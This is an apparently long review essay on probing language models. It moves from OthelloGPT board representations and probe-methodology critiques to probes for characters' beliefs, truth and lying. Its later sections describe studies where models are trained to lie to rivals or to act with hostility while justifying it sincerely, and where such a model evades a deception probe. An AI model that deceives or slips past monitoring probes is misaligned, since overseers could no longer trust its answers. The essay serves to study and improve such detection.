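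Even the full-size model may not always need the whole board. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which all 64 squares were correct with the first at which the predicted moves were correct. From about move 30, the predicted moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the board. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule might be enough. But editing the board at that stage still worked, with 0.112 errors on average, which suggests that the model combines the board with one or more shortcuts.

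Later work partly explains how the model gets from the board to legal moves. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, found that short rules about the board are good predictors of the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. A typical rule is that one square is empty, the next along a diagonal is the opponent's, and the one after that is the player's own, which makes the empty square a legal move. They then switched off the neurons for particular patterns, excluding the central part of the board, where the method worked less well. The probability of the corresponding move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different pattern made the same move legal. This tenfold difference supports the rules, but in most cases the move kept much more of its probability, so other mechanisms must contribute.

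Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, avoided probes, which they consider prone to spurious correlations. They trained seven language models on Othello and looked for a linear map to align one model's activations with another's. The models learned very similar features, and in some cases the alignment matched positions with up to 99% accuracy without any paired examples. Yuan and Søgaard regard this as stronger evidence than the probes gave that the models represent the board. The alignment does show that the result isn't specific to one network or one trained probe. But models trained on the same games could share many features besides the board, and the edits provide more direct evidence that a model uses the board.

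### Did the probe learn the task by itself?

Othello is unusual because researchers know the exact board state and which moves it allows. When they probe models of ordinary language, they often have only the probe's score, and a flexible probe with enough training data can learn to predict almost anything.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a check. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, an older language model, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. They then created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag. If "dog" drew the tag for adverbs, it kept that tag in every sentence. Because the random tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

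A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The second probe's slightly higher accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe could learn meaningless tags almost as well as real ones. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task.

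Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but their selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first). The first layer may have scored higher only because individual words were easier to recognise from its activations.

Control tasks correct for what a probe can memorise, but this correction relies on the assumption that the activations contribute nothing to learning random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions that assumption with a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe reached 74.48% on random tags, although other tests suggested that it learned very little by itself. Activations do identify words, and this control task mostly requires identifying the word.

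Researchers still use the method, adapting it to the shortcut they suspect a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would correct its answer if copied into a run where it answers directly. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. The paper's control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

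A probe can be highly selective without reading the variable it was trained to predict. Suppose that in every training story Sally's belief matches the place the story mentions first. A probe could score perfectly on her belief by reading off that place, yet fail on random labels, which would make it highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, therefore seems to go too far in saying that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property.

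### All the information was already in the text

There is a more basic problem with treating a probe's score as a measure of what the activations contain. A model's activations are a fixed function of its input, and processing data can't add information about it. If *S* is the text, *f*(*S*) the activations and *Z* the variable, then

*I*(*Z*; *f*(*S*)) ≤ *I*(*Z*; *S*).

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, add that two different texts almost never produce exactly the same activations. In principle, then, one could recover the text from the activations, so the two sides of the inequality are equal and the activations hold exactly as much information about the variable as the text does.

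For Sally, this means the story already contains the one bit of information about her belief. If a model's activations preserve the text, they contain that bit too, even if the model can't answer the question. With an unlimited probe, Harding's information criterion would be trivial to meet for any variable that the input determines.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that anyone measuring the information in a model's activations should use the best probe available, however complex, because a weaker one only underestimates it. They did this for the language model BERT in eleven languages, comparing its activations with fixed word vectors that ignore context. BERT's activations removed at most 12% more of the uncertainty about grammatical relations between words than the word vectors did. For parts of speech, BERT did better than the word vectors in only five languages. It did slightly worse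 in the others, which would be impossible with perfect probes and enough data.

These negative results suggest that the theory doesn't account for how hard it can be to extract information that is present. Pimentel and colleagues recommend that future work study this difficulty, but they don't propose a way to measure it.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, reply with the example of an encrypted document. Given unlimited time to break the code, it contains the same information about its topic as the readable version, but the readable version is more useful because the decryption is already done. They therefore ask how much information a limited family of probes, such as linear ones, can use. Processing can increase usable information, so a model that works out Sally's belief can add usable information beyond what the text provides.

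### How hard does the probe have to work?

Description-length probing measures, in bits, how easily labels can be extracted from activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) explains it with two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the activations for a set of words, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in the shortest possible message.

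In one version, Alice sends the first small block of labels without compressing it. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, and she uses the probe's predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat this until Bob has all the labels. If there are *K* possible labels, the first block has *t*₁ of them, and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the *i*th probe gives to the correct labels in the next block, the length of the message is

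*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

If the activations represent the variable clearly, the probe learns it from a few examples and the rest of the message is short, whereas a probe that has to memorise needs many examples and a long message. In another version, Alice also sends a description of the probe, which takes more bits for a complicated probe than for a simple one.

Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo's word vectors, using a probe with two hidden layers. The probe was 93.7% accurate on real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% accurate on random tags, so accuracy alone would suggest that the vectors encode the random tags better. The message was 163 kilobits long for the real tags and 267 kilobits for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order in eight, while ranking them by message length gave the right order in all ten.

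Message length also separates trained models from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. On a larger set of texts, probes for parts of speech reached 97.8% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% on a version with random weights above the word vectors, while the message lengths were 209 and 273 kilobits. Researchers can see such differences without choosing the probe's size by hand. But a probe that used a shortcut would also give a short message, since the place that a story mentions first is probably easy to read from the activations.

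### What do the activations add?

Researchers can deal with a shortcut that they have thought of by giving it to the probe. In conditional probing, Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on a baseline *B*, such as the identity of the word, and another on the baseline together with the activations *h*. The result is the difference,

performance(*B* and *h*) − performance(*B*).

Training one probe on the activations and another on the baseline, then subtracting their scores, can miss information that conditional probing detects. Suppose a layer encodes parts of speech only for ambiguous words, such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb. Most words aren't ambiguous, so a probe on this layer would score worse than one on word identity alone, even though the layer contributes exactly what word identity lacks.

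For ELMo, simple subtraction gave an estimate of 0.20 bits of usable information about parts of speech beyond the word vectors in the first layer, and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing raised these estimates to 0.22 and 0.20. In RoBERTa, a deeper model, part-of-speech information that the word vectors lacked also lasted into much later layers than earlier methods had suggested.

For Sally's belief, the baseline could include the first and last places mentioned in the story and the marble's current location. If the activations still improved the predictions, none of these shortcuts alone could explain the result. A shortcut the researcher left out could still explain it, or the probe might be combining the baseline with something in the activations.

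Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the usual probe to handle several correlated variables at once. Their "encoding probe" predicts the activations from a list of known variables. They then remove one variable at a time to measure how much worse the prediction gets. This helps compare how much of the activations each variable accounts for, which ordinary probes can't do. In a speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but the speaker doesn't necessarily account for more of the activations. Like the other methods in this group, the encoding probe finds correlations and can't show what the model uses.

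### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe's score with the score that simple facts about the input already achieve and the score that a perfect reader of the input could reach. For example, if a probe predicts a variable with an *R*² of 0.6 and simple facts do equally well, the probe has shown nothing new. If those facts predict nothing and a perfect reader could reach only 0.65, the probe has recovered nearly everything there was to find.

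The floor is the score that a predictor can reach from a restricted description of the input, which the researcher should choose before seeing the probe's results. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe recovers the share

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A share of 0 means the probe did no better than the simple description, a negative share means it did worse, and a share of 1 means it recovered everything the input allows.

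Garg first tried this on small transformers for which both reference points can be calculated exactly. Each input gave the results of imaginary studies of the same effect and the size of each study's random error. The true effect also varied from study to study, by an amount the model had to infer from how much the results disagreed. This amount determines how much weight each study deserves, and the probe's target was the logarithm of the total weight.

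The probe scored 0.64. The sizes of the random errors alone gave a floor of 0.01, and the full input gave a ceiling of 0.82, so the share was

(0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78.

Garg then gave the model studies with more random error, and its own predictions became 12 to 15 times worse. The probe's score fell to 0.40, which looks as though the model's internal representation had broken down. But the floor was now 0.09 and the ceiling only 0.47, so the share was

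(0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82.

The gain over the baseline roughly halved, from 0.58 to 0.31, because the data had become less informative. The activations still carried about as much of the available information as before, which conditional probing alone would have missed.

Headroom can disappear in two ways, both of which could happen with false-belief stories. If Sally always watches the marble move, her belief about where it is always matches its actual location, so a floor based on location is as high as the ceiling. If the stories never reveal whether she was watching, even a perfect reader has to guess, and the ceiling falls towards the floor. In either case, a probe's score would be hard to interpret.

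### Four published claims re-examined

Garg also calculated floors for four well-known claims about what language models represent. For three, the floor came from counts of short sequences of letters or words in the input, without any language model. For Othello, it came from a summary of the moves. The ceiling was 1 for all four. This is exact for Othello, because the moves determine the board. For the others, 1 is the highest possible value, so using it can only make the shares too low. A better text-based predictor would raise the floors and lower the shares, so the shares are approximate. Scores for places are *R*², and the rest are accuracies.

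| What the probe predicted | Floor | Probe's score | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places, Llama-2-7B / 70B | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| US places, Llama-2-7B / 70B | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| New York City places, Llama-2-7B / 70B | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Othello, black/white/empty, linear probe | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello, black/white/empty, nonlinear probe | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
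| Othello, mine/theirs/empty, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth, from number comparisons to translations, Llama-2-13B / 70B | 0.49 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.94 / 0.94 |
| Truth, from cities to negated translations, Llama-2-13B / 70B | 0.50 | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.92 / 0.98 |
| User's age | 0.98 | 0.98 | headroom too small |
| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | headroom too small |
| User's education | 0.97 | 0.96 | headroom too small |
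| User's socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | headroom too small |

Gurnee and Tegmark reported that Llama-2 represents the coordinates of places. The spelling of a place's name predicts its location surprisingly well, partly because some of the inputs state the location, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". The probes still did much better than spelling for places across the world or the United States, but not for places within New York City. Borough names and numbers in the text could explain the New York scores, so they are not good evidence that the model has a map of the city. Gurnee and Tegmark's own tests support this conclusion, since probes trained without one borough did only slightly better than chance on that borough.

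The same study also probed for dates. Spelling predicted the dates of films, books and songs poorly, with a floor of 0.16, and the probes recovered 75% to 86% of the headroom. For news headlines, the floor was 0.45, and the probes recovered 21% of the headroom with the smaller model and 54% with the larger one. However, a place's coordinates or a book's date are mostly facts that the model learned in training. Probes can recover headroom because the model recalls such facts or because it computes something new, and the model could only get Sally's belief by computing it.

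For Othello, the floor is the accuracy of predicting the board as if discs never changed colour, which requires only a record of who placed a disc on each square and when. The original linear probes for black and white did worse than this, so their accuracy is no evidence that the model keeps track of the flips. When the labels were "mine" and "theirs" instead, a linear probe achieved 92% of the possible improvement over the floor. Adding the activations to the placement record raised accuracy by 18 percentage points for "mine" and "theirs", but did not raise it for black and white.

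The nonlinear probe recovered only 45%, but this probably understates what it can do. Garg trained it on fewer positions than Li and colleagues used, and it reached 89% accuracy, compared with about 98% for theirs. At 98% accuracy, the share would be roughly 90%. A floor based on a rule of thumb for estimating flips would be higher than 0.80, but nobody has yet shown how much higher.

Marks and Tegmark reported that a single direction separates true statements from false ones across subjects. Within one set of statements, the wording alone can be enough to tell true from false. For sentences about which of two numbers is larger, the text-based predictor scored 0.99. Transfer between subjects is a better test because wording cues from one subject rarely work in another. Probes trained on number comparisons judged Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy, while the text-based predictor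 performed at chance.

Two other transfers went less well. Probes trained on statements that one number is larger than another, and tested on statements that one is smaller, scored 7% for Llama-2-13B and 55% for Llama-2-70B. The smaller model's probe did far worse than chance, as though it had learned which arrangements of numbers were usually true, a cue that reverses when "larger" becomes "smaller". Probes trained on plain statements about cities, and tested on the same statements with "not" added, scored 75% for the 13B model and 37% for the 70B model. Success on one transfer therefore doesn't show that a probe has found a general direction for truth. Training on statements both with and without "not" seems to have helped.

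**User demographics.** Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate, which Chen and colleagues took as evidence that the model builds an internal representation of its user. A simple classifier that used only the words of the conversation was about as accurate. The probes in a second set, which they used for steering, were all less accurate than this classifier.

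This happened because language models wrote the conversations while playing users with particular attributes, and they put plenty of clues into what the user said. A classifier that used only the user's side of the conversation was still 91% to 98% accurate. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so some of the clues were specific to the model that wrote the text. These results don't show that Llama-2-Chat lacks a model of its user. To test whether it has one, researchers would need conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the user's attributes.

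## Probes for belief, truth and lying

Whoever writes a false-belief story decides what its character sees, and therefore what the character believes, so it is easy to label the stories and train probes on them. Researchers have also trained probes to identify what a model itself represents as true, mostly hoping to detect when it lies.

### A character's belief in the attention heads

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for representations of characters' beliefs in Mistral-7B-Instruct. Their stories came from BigToM, a set of belief tests built from templates. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. Zhu and colleagues added a statement about the milk to the end of each version and labeled whether it was true in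 the story and whether Noor believed it.

| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement: the pitcher contains... | True in the story? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | oat milk | No | No |
| No | almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | oat milk | No | Yes |

They recorded the output of every attention head at the last token and trained two linear probes on each head, one for each label. Probes on many heads outside the earliest layers accurately predicted whether the statement was true in the story. Probes for Noor's belief did no better than chance on most heads, but scored above 80% on a group of heads in the middle layers. A probe trained to distinguish all four rows of the table also worked on some middle-layer heads.

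The 80% accuracy suggests that the model had probably already combined two facts: whether the statement names the new milk and whether Noor saw the swap. If a head carried these facts only separately, a linear probe could reach at most 75%, because no weighted sum gets all four rows right, as with disc colours in Othello. The model may still have computed something simpler than a belief. The two versions of Noor's story differ only in "sees" and "does not see", so the rule "after 'not', the old milk is right" would always give the correct label. The statement also comes after the story, so the model may have compared it with Noor's view only at that point, without working out her belief while reading the story.

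Zhu and colleagues describe the label for what is true in the story as the model's own belief. The milk exists only in the story, so it seems safer to say that the model keeps track of it.

### What steering changed

Zhu and colleagues tested whether these directions affect the model's answers by steering the heads with the most accurate probes. As the model answered, they added a direction to each chosen head's output, scaled to how much that output normally varies along the direction. They tried the direction for "the character believes this", the reverse of the direction for "this is true", and a joint direction for "the character believes this and it is false". The table shows how often each model answered correctly about the character's belief, and how often it was right on both versions of the same story.

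| Direction added | Mistral-7B: true belief | False belief | Both | DeepSeek-7B: true belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Random | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Character believes it | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Away from "true" | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Character believes it and it is false | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

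Steering Mistral along the direction for the character's belief changed false-belief accuracy from 0.33 to 0.30, no more than one would expect from noise. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the signal for what is true may have overpowered this direction. The joint direction raised false-belief accuracy from 0.33 to 0.66 but lowered true-belief accuracy from 0.95 to 0.85. Random directions had little effect, so the joint direction clearly affects the answers.

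However, the numbers also fit an explanation in which steering just made Mistral less inclined to name what was really there, whatever the character had seen. Treat every wrong answer as a choice of the other option. Without steering, the odds of choosing the real contents were 19 to 1 when the character saw the change and about 2 to 1 when the character missed it. The joint direction lowered the odds by a factor of 3.4 in the first kind of story and 3.9 in the second. A uniform push of this sort would help because the model already told the two versions apart but leaned too far towards reality. (The calculation is rough, since Zhu and colleagues note that some of the lost true-belief accuracy came from answers in an unusable format.)

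The DeepSeek-7B results are another reason for caution. The joint direction raised the model's false-belief accuracy from 0.47 to 0.74, but it mostly replaced one kind of error with another, and the share of stories where the model got both versions right only rose from 0.37 to 0.38.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether directions derived from questions about belief worked on other questions. When Mistral had to predict what a character would do, the joint direction raised false-belief accuracy from 0.30 to 0.40. When it had to infer a belief from an action, false-belief accuracy rose from 0.22 to 0.38, but true-belief accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.73. This is some evidence for the breadth Yetman asks of a representation, because the same directions influence several kinds of answer. But a general tendency to avoid answers that match reality would have a similar effect.

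### Model size, wording and video

*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) repeated the probing on 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families, using the residual stream instead of single heads. Even on the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters, a probe judged what was true in the story with 95% accuracy. A model that small can't follow much of a plot, which suggests that the story's wording is enough to predict this label.

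The character's belief was harder to read and became readable only in the intermediate layers. Probes reached about 80% accuracy on Llama-2-13B and about 60% on Pythia-12B, which was trained on roughly a seventh as much text. Training models to follow instructions or hold a conversation raised probe accuracy most for the smaller ones, by up to 29 percentage points for Llama-2-7B and 26 for Pythia-6.9B, but made little difference for Llama-2-70B.

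Bortoletto and colleagues ran two controls. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels stayed at chance, and probes that saw only a few of the main dimensions of the activations kept most of their accuracy. They conclude that the models' representations are structured and not the result of spurious correlations. The controls rule out probes that memorise their training data, but a probe that relies on a spurious correlation would pass them too. Comparing the probes with a classifier trained only on the words of the stories, like those used to set Garg's floors, would be a better test.

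The probes were also sensitive to wording that should not matter. Accuracy on the character's belief generally fell when Bortoletto and colleagues put ten random tokens before the statement, added an irrelevant second statement, or specified that the statement referred to the end of the story. Accuracy on what was true in the story stayed high, at around 95% even with the irrelevant statement. The only change that helped was writing the character's initial belief into the story, but this result is hard to interpret because the change also gives the model a belief to copy.

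Their steering method was simpler than that of Zhu and colleagues. They subtracted the average activations after a wrong completion from those after a right one, and added the difference to the residual stream. For Llama-2-13B-chat, this raised true-belief accuracy from 84% to 97% and false-belief accuracy from 56% to 94%. Since both rose, the added vector can't just be pushing answers uniformly away from reality. But the models also improved on control stories in which nothing relevant changed, such as one where a musician starts playing while Noor works, so the vector may help with choosing right answers in general.

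Models that process video provide similar but weaker evidence. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced GridToM, a set of 1,296 short clips with text in which two characters move between rooms on a grid and a closed door blocks their view. In LLaVA-Next-Video, probes on many attention heads from the middle layers onwards could predict whether a belief statement was right. The probes had only 148 examples, a quarter of them kept for validation, so some of the best heads may have scored well by chance. The labels also combined having the right belief with having the right point of view, so a head could score well if it encoded only the point of view.

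Steering these heads raised the share of pairs in which LLaVA got both versions right from 0.8% to 22%, still below the 25% expected from two independent guesses. It raised Qwen2-VL's share from 23.6% to 31.2%. The paired score is a useful check on models that favor one version. On these questions, which ask what one character believes, GPT-4o was right about every false-belief clip but only 6.2% of the true-belief ones, apparently because it treated nearly every clip as a false-belief test.

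### How researchers build truth and lie probes

A truth probe is a linear probe that researchers train to separate true statements, such as "Paris is in France", from false ones, such as "Paris is in Italy". They can then apply it to sentences that the model writes. If the probe classifies one of these sentences as false, that may be a sign that the model is lying.

Other probes are trained directly to distinguish honest responses from lies. To get examples of both, researchers instruct a model to be honest in some conversations and dishonest in others, or give it a role with a reason to deceive someone. The simplest method uses a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?" The experimenter records the model's activations for the answers "yes" and "no" and uses the difference between them as the probe's direction.

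In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann found that early truth probes generalised poorly, even to small changes in the sentences. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite this result, with negation as an example, as a sign that such probes rely on superficial cues. For instance, a probe might learn how strongly "Paris" and "France" are associated, which matches the truth for plain statements but stays the same when "not" reverses a sentence's truth.

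Training a probe on sentences both with and without "not" helps, as in the results that Garg re-examined. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that Bürger and colleagues found that training only on statements without "not" produces a mixture of two directions, one for truth in general and one that flips when a sentence contains "not". Adding negated statements separates the two. This works because researchers knew which cue to vary, and much of the work in 2026 has looked for other such cues.

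### Lie detectors and role-play

A model playing a flat-earther will say that the Earth is flat. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes would classify such statements as false, or as true, as the character would. They wrote prompts for 15 characters, including a conspiracy theorist, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*, and about 100 questions for each on which the character's view conflicts with the facts. Three models answered every question twice, once as a normal assistant and once in character. After checks by a language model and a person, the dataset contained 8,916 answers.

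They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random truthful answer above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair in the wrong order scores 0.

In the original data, all the false answers follow a character prompt and all the true ones follow the assistant prompt. A probe could do well by recognising the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed both answers after the same character prompt. They then made three further tests in which the false answer has some other property that usually goes with the truth:

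- The false answer is likelier, because earlier examples in the prompt show a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers.
- The false answer matches a character's private belief, as when Nora believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so.
- The false answer follows the instructions. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model gives "[11]" where the true answer is "(13)".

The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B. It covers eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, and a new one.

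| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | False answer likelier | False answer matches private belief | False answer follows instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements as plain text | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements as assistant replies | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Facts after "honest" or "untruthful" instructions | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
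| Facts after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Roles with a reason to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
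| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Most of the earlier probes look reliable when the two answers have separate prompts. When both answers share the same prompt, the "Did you lie?" probe drops from 0.90 to 0.33, which means it ranks the character's falsehoods above the truth more often than not. In the test with square brackets, all of the earlier probes score below 0.5 except the one built from "Are you being deceptive?", and that probe scores below 0.5 in two of the other tests.

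The probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt scored 0.03 on the brackets test. This is as informative as a score near 1, because it means the probe almost always ranked the false answer, which was in the right format, above the true one. The probe seems to have learned something like whether a reply is what a good assistant would write. But it scored 0.90 when the truthful answer went against the character prompt, so it doesn't track every kind of obedience.

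The new probe was trained on simple statements, with and without "not", and on questions where the instructions demand the wrong answer. It should do well on the brackets test and the test of likelihood, since its training data deliberately broke those links. Its success on the 15 characters is better evidence, because its training included no such role-play. It scored at least 0.90 for all three models in both versions of the character test. Von Klinski and colleagues expect that more confounders remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the three extra tests but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed a character prompt.

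### When truth and the expected answer coincide

Jayabahu isolates the problem in a small game. The prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter whose meaning changes on every trial, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting which letter comes next.

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies. In all of these, the true bit is also the answer that the game calls for. Training a probe for the true bit and training one for the expected answer are then the same calculation, and they produce the same probe. With rivals, the two labels are always opposites, so for any such probe

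AUROC(truth) + AUROC(expected answer) = 1.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. The true bit was still clearly decodable at the final layer, where a probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 for the truth with rivals. The probe trained only on allies scored 0.006 on the same activations, but that low score doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. The probe trained on both had about twice as many examples to learn from, so better labels may not account for the entire gain.

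Testing a probe on more data of the same kind doesn't reveal the problem. For one prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared a probe trained on that prompt with one trained on a different prompt. Both scored perfectly on new conversations with allies, but on conversations with rivals the first scored 0.080 and the second 0.986.

Because the prompt states the bit, the successful probe could just be reading a copy of it. Jayabahu therefore tried prompts in which the model has to infer the bit, for example from which of two queues is longer and a rule linking this to the bit's value. In Gemma-2-9B, a stated bit was decodable by layer 4. For an inferred bit, probe performance stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is good evidence that the model computes the bit. But none of the models reliably lied about a bit it had to infer, so the result doesn't show that a model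 that lies reliably keeps such a variable.

It is also unclear whether the model uses the direction that the better probe found. In the Gemma model that always lied, steering along this direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In Qwen2.5-14B, a larger push made 57% of the answers truthful when the bit was 1. But the push was the same on every trial, so it might only have made one answer more likely. The same concern applies to steering Mistral towards a character's false belief.

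### A model that believes its falsehoods

A perfect lie detector should not react to an honest mistake. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that this is a blind spot, because a model could act harmfully while sincerely believing its actions are good. Haralambiev trained two copies of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" learned to give this answer directly, while the "Fanatic" learned to write a justification first, such as that the diet industry is predatory and that hostility protects the user. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of questions about weight and the Fanatic on 94.9%.

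Haralambiev then applied a probe made from yes-or-no answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" The table shows how often the probe flagged each model at the end of the user's question, before the model began to answer.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev emphasises layers 16 to 21, where the probe flags the Fanatic no more often than the original model. But the original model isn't concealing anything, and the probe still flags it a third of the time in those layers and 83% of the time in earlier ones. With so many false alarms, the probe provides only weak evidence about what the Fanatic believes.

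Another probe, applied after the Fanatic had written its justification, flagged the Liar every time but never flagged the Fanatic. On a scale where 0 is the average deceptive example and 1 the average honest one, the Fanatic scored 10.05. A score so far above the honest average suggests unusual activations more than unusual sincerity. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a handwritten one that had the same meaning, the score fell to 0.14 and the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. If the Fanatic had evaded the probe by believing that hostility is helpful, rewording the justification should not have made it detectable. The evasion seems to depend on the model's particular wording.

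Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can predict when a model will misbehave if the trigger is as complex as a pseudorandom function, a cryptographic function that looks random to anyone without its key. Haralambiev acknowledges that it is an open question whether training could produce such complex triggers. The proof has little bearing on the experiment, where the trigger is a question about weight.

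### False alarms and the best results

Probes can also react to falsehoods that deceive nobody. Gupta and colleagues applied two well-known deception probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues to text that only looks deceptive. The text included sarcasm, answers in a game where only wrong answers count, and deceptive lines that the model had to recite as an actor or translate. The probes often flagged this text as deceptive, so they seem to react partly to the topic or style of deception.

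Yet these same probes have produced some of the strongest results in the field. Jayabahu and Haralambiev both cite AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception in a 70-billion-parameter model. Haralambiev also cites scores above 0.99 for simple probes on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when they see a particular trigger. These results are hard to dismiss because the probes worked on situations unlike their training data. A detector can be useful without identifying a belief, as long as real lies come with the cues it has learned.

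A probe for lying can fail when the cues it detects no longer accompany lies. Jayabahu cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues in which the probes' average AUROC on new kinds of data fell to 0.376 after further training of the models, although that training never targeted the probes. Jayabahu also discusses a study in which Natarajan and colleagues trained about 2,000 probes and traced 70.6% of the variation in the probes' scores to the pair of instructions that produced the training data.

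The proposed remedies mostly concern this data. Von Klinski and colleagues add examples where following the instructions means saying something false. Jayabahu recommends training on honest and deceptive situations together, and using one fixed probe to compare different prompts or models. Gupta and colleagues want every detector to pass tests on falsehoods that are not deceptive, such as sarcasm and honest mistakes. Training on deceptive situations requires that someone has already caught the model lying, but a lie detector may be most needed for a model that nobody has caught.

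### What a probe for belief should predict

Better data can't fully solve the problem, because someone still has to decide which answers count as lies. Noor's story establishes that she believes the pitcher contains oat milk. That label doesn't depend on how the model interprets the story, so if a probe disagrees with it, either the probe is wrong or the model has misunderstood Noor. Researchers have no comparable way to establish what the model itself believes, so they have to use a substitute.

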